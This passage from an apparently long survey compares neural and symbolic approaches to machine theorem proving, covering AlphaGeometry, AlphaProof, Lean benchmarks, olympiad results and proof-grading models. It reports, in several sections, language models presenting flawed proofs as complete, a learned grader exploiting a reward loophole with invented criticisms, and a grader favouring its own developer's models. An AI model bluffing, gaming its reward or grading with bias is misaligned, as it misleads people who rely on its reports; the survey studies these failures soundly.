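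Euler Net did worse. It scored 99.8% on test images like those in its training data, but only 56% on randomly generated ones. After 19 rounds of training on its own mistakes it reached 97.8%, yet on a new set of 14,000 syllogisms it scored 76%, with perfect results on just 8 of the 24 valid types. Dong and colleagues also found that after learning to reject one kind of faulty picture, it still handled other kinds unreliably, such as pictures with half-circles. They are right that no finite set of tests can prove that a network is correct on every possible input, but this doesn't show that the network is wrong on some of them, or that no training method could produce one that is right on all of them.

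The claim is weakest for models that write out their steps or use tools. Dong and colleagues say briefly that a chain of thought helps with long arguments but not with a single-step inference such as a syllogism, and they do not discuss tools. But a syllogism can be divided into smaller steps. Every object is either an A or not, a B or not, and a C or not, which makes eight types of object. Whether the premises and conclusion are true depends only on which of the eight types exist, so there are 2⁸ = 256 cases. A model could go through them in writing, looking for a counterexample in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If there is none, the syllogism is valid. A model that can run code could do the same without slips in a few lines. It would still have to translate the premises correctly, just as a mathematician who uses Lean has to state the right theorem.

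## Experiments on hybrid provers

Theorems about computation set limits on what a prover can do, but only experiments can show how well a particular prover works and what each part contributes. Since 2024, researchers have tested several hybrid provers on competition problems, sometimes with parts removed. The best documented are AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, both from Google DeepMind. Newer systems have outperformed them, but few were published with such detailed experiments.

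### Ways to combine a network with symbols

In guided search, a symbolic program tracks the proof and determines which steps are legal, while a network suggests which ones to try. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) puts AlphaGo and AlphaProof in this group. In both systems, the network works through a symbolic structure, such as a tree of moves or proof steps, instead of occasionally calling an outside tool.

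Another design inserts symbolic knowledge into the network. Programmers can build it into the network's layout, train the network to imitate a symbolic system, or add symbolic labels to the training data. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) recommends a repeating cycle in which one program translates rules into a network, the network learns from data, and another program extracts improved rules. For example, a network might learn from pictures of towers that if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. Once extracted, the rule applies to towers of any height. But d'Avila Garcez calls extraction the main bottleneck and thinks it may be impossible for large language models.

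In a looser design, a language model writes a proof and sends it to a checker such as Lean. If the checker reports an error, the model can try again. In the terms of the dispute between Hinton and his critics, guided search and inserted knowledge are both built-in hybrids. A language model with a checker can be tool-using, checker-trained or both.

There is little evidence that inserting knowledge into neural networks helps much. In a 2025 review, *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI*, Lappin found mostly small gains. Adding grammatical trees to the language models BERT and RoBERTa usually improved their accuracy on language tasks by 1% to 2%. Handcrafted features raised the overlap between a network's outlines of brain aneurysms and the correct outlines from 0.916 to 0.968, on a scale from 0 to 1. A network with logical units diagnosed diabetes slightly better than a standard statistical method,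 but its designers did not compare it with the same network without those units. Lappin adds that such gains tend to shrink as the ordinary networks get more training data.

Lappin found more promising results when the neural and symbolic parts stayed separate. In one experiment, the language model GPT-4o translated optimisation problems into a form for a conventional solver, and the pair did much better than GPT-4o alone. The same arrangement worked poorly with Llama 3.1, so Lappin describes the advantage of separate parts as a conjecture. The review covers no theorem provers and only models that are now old, so it provides little direct evidence about mathematics. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof are a better test, and both keep the parts separate.

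### AlphaGeometry

Many geometry problems become easy once somebody draws an extra point or line. Finding the right one is hard because there are infinitely many to choose from. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced AlphaGeometry in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. AlphaGeometry uses a neural network to choose which points or lines to add and a symbolic engine to do all the deduction.

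Their simplest example is the theorem that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C:

1. The engine starts from AB = AC and applies its rules until they produce nothing new. It does not reach the conclusion.
2. The network reads the problem and proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine resumes with two new facts: BD = DC, and D lies on the line BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so their angles at B and C are equal. These are also the angles of the original triangle, which completes the proof.

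On harder problems, the network and engine take turns until they find a proof or reach a limit of 16 rounds. In each round, the system keeps the 512 most promising sets of constructions. The network is a small transformer with 151 million parameters.

The engine has two components. One applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y". The other does algebra with lengths, ratios and angles. Suppose that it has found

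a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d,

where each letter is the logarithm of a length, so that equal ratios become equal differences. The equations give 2b = a + c and 2d = a + c. Therefore b = d, and the two lengths are equal. The components pass their results back and forth until neither can add anything, which usually takes from a few seconds to a few minutes.

Few geometry proofs existed in a form a computer could read, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own training data. They produced nearly a billion random sets of geometric assumptions and had the engine deduce what it could from each. For every conclusion, another program worked backwards to find the assumptions and steps its proof needed. Some proofs used points that did not appear in the theorem. In one example, the proof that line HA is perpendicular to BC also uses points D and E. The program moved the construction of D and E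 out of the assumptions and into the proof, so the network learned to supply such points itself.

After removing duplicates, the researchers had 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which used extra points. They trained the network on the whole set and then fine-tuned it on the 9 million. None of the test problems appeared in the data.

The test consisted of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2000.

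| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing proofs in prose | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic procedure | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules proposing points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on the 9 million proofs with extra points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, without the fine-tuning | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

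The researchers estimated that an average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of these problems and an average silver medallist 22.9. The comparison is rough because the test left out the quarter of olympiad geometry problems that AlphaGeometry's language could not express, such as those about inequalities.

Several rows are ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to measure the effect. Without the network, the system solved 11 fewer problems. It solved four fewer when the network was trained only on proofs with extra points, even though the network never has to write the other kind of proof during the test. Apparently the network proposes better points if it has learned what the engine can do with them. Other reductions had a similar effect. The system still solved 21 problems with a fifth of the training data, or when it considered 8 sets of constructions at a time instead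 of 512.

### How much did the network matter?

Later researchers showed that symbolic programs could do much better than these baselines. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) returned to the procedure that the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. It turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

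The theorem about equal angles shows how this works. Put B at (−b, 0), C at (b, 0) and A at (x, y). The assumption AB = AC becomes

(x + b)² + y² = (x − b)² + y², or 4bx = 0.

The conclusion that the slopes at B and C are equally steep becomes

y/(x + b) = y/(b − x), or 2xy = 0.

The two are related by the identity

4b × 2xy = 2y × 4bx.

The right-hand side is zero by assumption, so the conclusion holds unless b = 0, which would mean that B and C were the same point. This method doesn't require anyone to think of the midpoint D, but harder problems produce huge polynomials, and the calculation gives a reader little idea of why the theorem is true.

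Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, although their software could not express four of the 30. On an ordinary laptop, 14 of the 15 took less than five seconds each. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, run side by side, solved 21 problems without a neural network. With the full AlphaGeometry in place of the symbolic engine, the total was 27.

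Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) posed an even more direct challenge in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. They kept AlphaGeometry's basic design but replaced the network with a simple program for choosing points. The system solved 25 problems when the program chose points at random, and 28 when it favoured points with special properties, such as a point where three lines happen to meet. The program finds such points by measuring an accurate diagram.

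Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs assumes without justification that three points lie on a line, so they give its score as 24. AlphaGeometry wrote its proofs in a special geometry language, so Lean's kernel never checked them. A symbolic engine can also make mistakes if its programmers implemented a rule incorrectly.

The original ablation removed every extra point along with the network, so the drop from 25 problems to 14 showed that extra points were important, but not that choosing them required a neural network. The random program succeeded without one. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) says AlphaGeometry uses a language model because purely symbolic deduction cannot introduce new objects. That is true of the deduction engine, but an ordinary program can introduce them, even at random.

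Duan and colleagues' comparison is not perfectly controlled either. Their engine ran about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and could handle two descriptions of the same point, so their program's choices may not fully explain its results. On a new set of 409 problems, their system solved 263 and AlphaGeometry 177, but they ran AlphaGeometry with a much smaller search than in the original experiment. The random program solved 204 of these problems, far fewer than the one that looked for special points, so good choices do help, whether they come from a network or from rules.

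The networks also improved. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a system that solved all 30 problems and 42 of a larger set of 50 covering every olympiad geometry problem from 2000 to 2024. Compared with AlphaGeometry, it had a better engine, a richer language and several larger networks that shared their results. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports a hybrid that solved 22 of the 30 using an existing mathematical language model fine-tuned on only 100,000 generated problems. Evidently, a network can learn to choose useful points by training on far fewer examples than AlphaGeometry used, at least if it has already been trained on some mathematics.

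### What an ablation measures

AlphaGeometry2's designers also tested its parts separately. On the set of 50 problems, the whole system solved 42 and the engine alone solved 16. The network alone produced no complete proofs, although most of its individual steps were valid. The system therefore solves 26 fewer problems without the network and 42 fewer without the engine. These losses add up to more than 42 because some problems require both parts and are counted twice. An ablation measures how much a particular system relies on a part, but it does not divide the credit between the parts.

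Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, by contrast, can partly replace each other. Together they solve 21 problems. Without Wu's method the number falls by 7, to 14, and without the engine it falls by 6, to 15. Either method can solve the other 8 problems by itself, so an ablation makes each one look less useful than it is.

The experiment without an engine is particularly easy to misread, because AlphaGeometry2's network was never meant to prove theorems alone. It had learned from whole proofs, but its designers judged it by how well its suggested points helped the engine. They had no reason to make it good at finishing proofs, since the engine always did that. To find out whether networks need such an engine, researchers would have to design and train a system without one, using similar resources, and compare the results.

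Nobody has run that exact comparison, but *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that Google's and OpenAI's systems, which write proofs in prose, each solved five of the six problems in 2025, enough for a gold medal. AlphaGeometry2's score of zero without its engine therefore does not reflect a limit of neural networks in general.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof covers more of mathematics than AlphaGeometry because it works in Lean. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's results in July 2024, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) gave a full account in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in November 2025.

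The system treats a proof as a one-player game. A position consists of the facts available and the goals that remain. A move is a Lean tactic, such as a command to rewrite an equation. Lean carries out the move and returns the new position, or rejects the move as invalid. The system loses one point for each tactic, so training favors short proofs.

A network with 3 billion connection strengths reads the position, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program then uses these outputs to explore a tree of possible proofs. It repeatedly follows the tactic with the highest score, which in simplified form is

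g^(T − 1) + c × P × √N / (n + 1).

T is the estimated number of steps left, and g is a number slightly below 1, so the first term favours tactics that seem close to completing a proof. P is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, N is the number of times the search has explored any tactic from this position, and n is the number of times it has explored this tactic. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term grows while the search tries other tactics, so the search eventually tries even a tactic that looks unpromising.

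AlphaProof learned in several stages:

1. The network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples of positions and tactics from human proofs in Mathlib.
2. A separate language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It made many versions of each, for a total of about 80 million formal statements.
3. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. Whenever Lean accepted a proof or disproof, the network trained on its steps.
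4. For an especially hard problem, another language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variations, such as special cases and generalisations. AlphaProof then trained on these and the original problem together.

Step 2 did not have to be accurate, because even a bad translation produces a precise statement, and proving or disproving it can be good practice. One weakness in Hinton's comparison between mathematics and Go is that a program for mathematics needs a source of worthwhile problems. Using even the bad translations is a neat solution, although people had written the original million problems.

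The experiments also support Hinton's idea that search can train intuition. The fully trained network solved about 30% of a set of olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search. Extra computing still helped on new problems, as this table shows (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
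|---|---|---|
| Search for 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search for 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Further training for 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Further training for 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The olympiad set contained 258 past problems, none in geometry. The Putnam test used 189 problems from a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Multiplying the search by 360 raised the olympiad score by about 10 percentage points. Training on variations of each problem added up to 15 more, a gain that the longer search had not achieved, but it required an enormous amount of computation.

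At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. They solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof had human help and more time than the contestants. Experts translated the five problems into Lean by hand, and one was so awkward to translate that their first attempts failed for a whole day. In a side experiment, DeepMind's translation model correctly formalised the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve, so AlphaProof may not have needed human translation to solve them. It took two to three days on each of these problems, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six. AlphaGeometry2 took less than 30 seconds on the geometry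 problem.

Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof. For these, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro used Python to produce 500 guesses, which included the correct answer every time. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong guesses for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

AlphaProof cannot attempt a proof without Lean, so removing Lean would not test whether neural networks need a symbolic system to prove theorems.

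### Lean provers in 2026

The main test for Lean provers has been PutnamBench, which contains 672 Putnam problems in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) compares several systems on it, and *Numina Fuse* (2026) gives the leaderboard as of 30 September 2026.

| System | Design | Problems solved out of 672 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover (7-billion-parameter version) | Network trained to write Lean, 192 attempts | 10 |
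| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Network trained to write Lean, 184 attempts with corrections | 86 |
| Seed-Prover | Network trained by reinforcement learning, with a medium computing budget | 329 |
| Aleph | General language model (GPT-5.2) working as an agent, up to three attempts | 668 |
| Aleph, Humanfia, NEAR AI and Forall, September 2026 | Various | 672, with answers supplied |
| Midas Prover, September 2026 | Not described on the leaderboard | 672, without answers supplied |

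The last two rows differ because some Putnam problems ask for a number or formula. Most of the top systems were given the answer and only had to prove it, whereas Midas Prover also had to find it. According to *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), the announcement that Aleph had solved PutnamBench came in January 2026. By autumn the benchmark could no longer distinguish the best systems.

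AlphaProof's 56.1% does not belong in this table because it comes from the smaller set of 189 problems. Many Putnam solutions are available in books and online, so a language model may have read an informal solution during training. The benchmark then tests how well the model can translate that solution into Lean, which is difficult but different from discovering a proof.

The designs changed along with the scores. AlphaProof trained a special network for Lean, but Aleph used a general language model that breaks a problem into parts and works on them over many steps. Aleph was also less expensive, costing an average of $68 per problem in its best run in the *Beyond the Library* table, while AlphaProof could use hundreds of chip-days.

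The 2025 Putnam competition is a smaller but more recent test. *LEAP* (2026) reports that the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the 12 problems when it had to write a whole Lean proof in one go, even with 128 attempts per problem. Goedel-Prover-V2 also solved none. LEAP, Axiom and Numina-Lean-Agent, which build proofs in stages and respond to feedback, solved all 12. Their total running times ranged from 822 to 3,889 minutes.

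The jump from 0 to 12 is good evidence for working in stages with feedback from a checker, but weaker evidence that language models cannot do the mathematics themselves. A model may produce the right argument and still fail because it gets the name of one library theorem wrong, which makes the whole file invalid. *Beyond the Library* separates the mathematics from the formalization in its own system, Theo. A language model first writes an informal proof without regard to how it will be expressed in Lean, and the rest of the system then translates and checks it.

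### When classical provers did better

Language models have not always been the better tool. In the Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao started in September 2024, volunteers asked which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others. They had about 22 million possible implications to settle and check in Lean.

One such question is whether the commutative law, x ∘ y = y ∘ x, implies the associative law, (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z). The game of rock, paper, scissors shows that it does not. Let x ∘ y be the winner when x plays y, and let x ∘ x be x. The order of the players makes no difference, so the commutative law holds. But

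(rock ∘ paper) ∘ scissors = paper ∘ scissors = scissors,

whereas

rock ∘ (paper ∘ scissors) = rock ∘ scissors = rock.

A symbolic program can search through thousands of small tables like this one. If an implication is true, a classical theorem prover can often find the chain of substitutions that proves it. The statements are short, the rules are simple and there are millions of cases, so speed and accuracy matter more than insight.

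Shreyas Srinivas, one of the participants, wrote in reply to Siddhartha Gadgil's Lean forum thread *Discussion* (2026) that modern AI had been "next to useless" in the project, while classical provers had excelled. He also mentioned another project, in which a solver for logical formulas had settled an open problem. Gadgil agreed that symbolic methods work much better in some areas and hybrids in others.

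This is one participant's recollection, without figures, and it concerns language models that are well out of date. It is still a useful counterexample to the claim that symbolic programs contribute only by checking what networks have found. It does not contradict Hinton's view that networks can learn to reason, since settling 22 million questions by hand would be impractical for a person too. Srinivas expected a language model that passes a problem to a solver to be more effective than a network alone.

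### Right answers from wrong symbols

A hybrid can follow all its rules and still assign the wrong meanings to its symbols, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, give the example of a driving system with a rule that it must stop for red lights and pedestrians. Its network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, because the car stops either way. The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may drive through red lights but must not hit pedestrians.

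Suppose a network takes pictures of two numbers and labels each one "odd" or "even". A symbolic program then applies a correct rule: the sum is even if the labels match and odd if they differ. The training signal depends only on whether the final answer is right. The network could therefore learn to label every odd number "even" and every even number "odd". The labels would still match in the same cases, so the program would give the right answer for every sum even though every label was wrong.

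Testing the system on sums of three numbers would expose the shortcut. Three odd numbers have an odd sum, but this network would label all three "even", and the program would conclude that the sum is even. More examples with two numbers would not help, because the correct and reversed labels give the same answer for every such sum.

Marra and colleagues describe an even simpler failure, in which a network must label three pictures of digits so that the first two add up to the third. It can always satisfy this rule by labelling every picture 0. Supplying the true sum as a number removes this shortcut. Two digits that sum to 0 must both be 0, and once the network can recognise 0, it can learn 1 from pairs that sum to 1. It can learn the remaining digits in the same way.

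Lean provers avoid this problem because the meanings of Lean's symbols don't depend on the network. Mathlib defines "odd" once, and a proof has to use that definition. The risk returns when a network translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean. On 50 representative olympiad problems, AlphaProof's translation model produced a correct Lean statement 60% of the time on its first try. The errors did little harm in training, but a user could end up with a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

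## Tests of language models that write proofs unaided

A language model can also write a proof in ordinary prose, with no symbolic engine to work out consequences and no checker to reject bad steps. To judge such a proof, researchers have to grade the argument as well as the answer. In early 2025 the grades for arguments and answers were far apart. By July 2026 AI systems were earning full marks for their proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), although the two best-known perfect scores came from systems that used tools.

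### Right answers with bad arguments

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on IneqMath, a set of 200 new olympiad-level inequality problems. Each problem asks for the best constant in an inequality or for the relation between two expressions, so its answer is short and easy to check.

A simple problem of this kind asks for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. Trying a few numbers suggests the answer. The ratio of a + b to √(ab) is 2 when a and b are both 1, 2.5 when they are 1 and 4, and about 3.3 when they are 1 and 9. A model that stopped there and answered "2" would be right, but it would have proved nothing. The proof starts from the fact that a square is never negative:

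(√a − √b)² = a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0, so a + b ≥ 2√(ab).

The two sides are equal when a = b, so no larger constant works.

Sheng and colleagues used five language-model judges. One checked the final answer. The other four looked for conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing steps, rounded numbers in place of exact ones, and arithmetic mistakes. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all five. On solutions that people had labelled, the judges were right 91% of the time on average, though the arithmetic judge was right only 71% of the time.

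| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

Grok 3 mini gave the most correct answers, but only about one in twelve of them had sound steps. Logical gaps were by far the most common fault, appearing in 85% of solutions on average, while only 6.8% contained a calculation error. A limit of 10,000 tokens per solution accounts for some of the low scores. With a higher limit, o3 reached about 31%, but o1 stayed at 8%.

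Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, used human graders and found much the same thing. They tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts with olympiad experience graded the proofs, with two marking each problem out of seven.

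The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 came first with an average of 12.6 points out of 42, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. None of the other seven scored more than 2.0. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models nearly always presented their solutions as complete. The only exceptions Petrov and colleagues mention are two attempts by o3.

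Training a model on final answers can lead it to misstate a result it has worked out correctly. Developers often tell a model to put its answer in a box so that a program can find it and give a reward. On a problem whose answer was "all even numbers", a model called QwQ worked out the even numbers correctly but then boxed only the number 2.

Petrov and colleagues also tried to replace their human graders with language models. Even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 awarded far too many points, in some cases about 20 times as many as the experts. The scores from o4-mini were closer to the experts' but favoured solutions by models from OpenAI, its own developer. This is a reason for some caution about IneqMath's judges too, although each had a much narrower task.

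These figures describe models from the first half of 2025 and went out of date within months. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the available models already had much of what they needed to solve many of the USA olympiad problems, and that small improvements would probably be enough. Machine Heart's *100k‑Token Natural‑Language Reasoning* describes a fairly small model from the Shanghai AI Lab that later reached gold-medal level on the USA and international olympiads. The model repeatedly wrote, checked and revised its solutions without external tools.

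### The olympiads of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said that the company's model worked under the same rules as the contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in natural language. Wei also said that the method was not specific to the task. The organisers had earlier asked OpenAI about a version of the contest in Lean. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison, said that the company declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language.

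IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions, which is good evidence that its proofs were correct. The evidence about how the two systems produced their proofs is weaker, because outsiders had to rely on the companies' own accounts. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says there were no formal rules for AI participation that year. According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the systems used or whether people had helped.

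Publicly available models did worse on the same problems, at least at first. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, reports scores below 40%. But *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, by Huang and Yang, reports gold-level results from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, three of the models that had done best in MathArena's tests. Huang and Yang prompted each model to check and revise its own proofs. Evidently these models could find more correct proofs than they produced at the first attempt, and much of the improvement came from checking.

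In 2026, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports 42 points for dots-note-3.0, a model from Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Huawei announced the same score for a system based on its assistant Celia, and 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the result. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

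Neither company's result came from a language model working alone. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) describes Huawei's entry as a system built for the contest. It translated problems into a formal representation and could call programs for symbolic calculation and drawing geometric figures. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) explains that Xiaohongshu's team built a larger system around a version of its model, which generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The team had not published its technical report by mid-August, and DataNorth does not identify the tools.

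| System | IMO score | Tools during the contest | Symbolic tools in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 35 | None, according to the company | Possible |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 35 | None reported | Possible |
| Huawei, 2026 | 42 | Symbolic calculation and geometry programs | No public account |
| Xiaohongshu, 2026 | 42 | Tools for evaluating and improving proofs | No public account by mid-August |

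The improvement from 35 to 42 does not show that tools caused it, because the problems and models had also changed. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that the strongest general models were also producing perfect runs on the 2026 problems by then. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, tested eight models and had the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the cut-off for gold, for 12 cents. The test was small and run by the company itself, but it suggests that gold-level proofs had become cheap a year after the first ones.

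Olympiad problems have known solutions and are designed for teenagers to solve in a few hours. In June 2026, the best AI system solved six of ten research-level problems, Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*.

### Training a network to grade proofs

Google and OpenAI have published little about how they trained their 2025 systems. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published much more. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model that learned to write proofs from the scores of another language model. Their method has four stages:

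1. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, and an existing model wrote solutions. Experts scored a sample of these as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). A language model, the grader, then learned to list the faults in a proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so giving 1 to a proof worth 0.5 earned a reward of 0.5.
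2. This reward had a loophole. The grader could correctly give a bad proof 0 while describing a fault that did not exist. Experts therefore scored the grader's criticisms, and a second grader learned from them to judge whether criticisms were accurate. Its rating then became part of the first grader's reward.
3. Another model, the prover, learned to write proofs that the grader would score highly. It also had to assess each of its own proofs, and part of its reward depended on the accuracy of this assessment.
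4. As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The researchers ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the second grader to confirm any faults it reported. The results became new training data for the grader. In the last two rounds of training, this automatic process replaced the human experts.

The loophole in stage 2 is that the grader can predict the right score but give bad criticisms, much as a model can reach the right answer through a bad argument. Adding the second grader raised the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the second grader itself, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the predicted scores less accurate.

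The reward in stage 3 discourages bluffing. In simplified form it is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

A worthless proof scores 0. If the prover rates it as perfect, the self-assessment also scores 0, and the total reward is 0. If the prover describes the faults accurately, the total reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives the full reward of 1. The prover therefore does best by finding and fixing faults before finishing, and reporting any that remain.

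For the hardest problems, the final model first wrote 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms, stopping when a proof passed all 64 assessments or after 16 rounds. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and four from the 2024 Chinese olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof, a great improvement on the models in *Proof or Bluff?*.

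### Can a learned grader replace a proof checker?

DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a learned grader can be good enough to train a strong prover. Whether the grader can also certify a proof depends on the kind of mistakes it makes.

If a grader had a 10% chance of detecting a subtle flaw in each of 64 independent assessments, the chance that it would miss the flaw every time would be 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But the assessments all come from the same network. If it has learned to accept a certain false step, it may accept that step every time, in which case repeating the assessment would not help detect the error.

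Even a very accurate grader can be unreliable on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every valid proof and only 1% of invalid ones, and a prover attempts an open problem 1,000 times and succeeds once. The grader will accept the valid proof and about ten invalid ones, so only about 9% of the proofs it accepts will be valid. On easy problems, where half the attempts are valid, that figure would be 99%. A proof checker such as Lean does not have this weakness, apart from rare bugs.

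A learned grader has the important advantage of reading ordinary prose, so nobody has to translate the problem into Lean and risk proving a mistranslated statement. It can also criticise arguments too incomplete for Lean to process. It is a good substitute for Lean in training and useful for a first check, but a surprising result still needs a formal proof or careful human referees.

### Changing the question

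Some researchers suspect that networks score well by recognising familiar types of problem and repeating familiar solutions, rather than by reasoning. One way to test this is to change details of a problem that should not matter.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did, and adding more conditions to a problem also lowered them.

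The largest drops, of up to 65%, came from adding an irrelevant remark. An invented example is "Ana fills 4 boxes with 6 apples each, and 5 of the apples are rather small. How many apples are there?" The answer is 24, but a model might subtract the 5. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current language models were probably not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data.

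Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks, because chance could explain much of the variation in scores. One model's score varied by more than 12 percentage points between sets of 100 questions, and another's by about 15. If a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The actual difference due to chance would be smaller because some questions are easier than others.

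Chance is a less convincing explanation of why so many models did better on the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that test questions leaked into the training data, which is plausible, but the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the stronger models in the study. Models misled by irrelevant details make a mistake similar to that of the children in Hinton's example, who work out a captain's age from the number of sheep. Such errors show that a reasoner is unreliable, but since people make them too, the errors cannot show that neural networks are unable to reason.

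Later models do better on some disguised problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro still did well at a block-stacking task when the researchers disguised the task's structure. The model's token use grew in proportion to the number of steps, as expected if it were tracing the connections one by one.

### Long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), is the best-known critique of neural reasoning. Several of the researchers also worked on GSM-Symbolic. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

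A simple method solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. To move n disks, the solver first moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made little difference. In a river-crossing puzzle, where actors and their agents have to share a small boat, the models failed with only three pairs, a version that takes 11 moves to solve.

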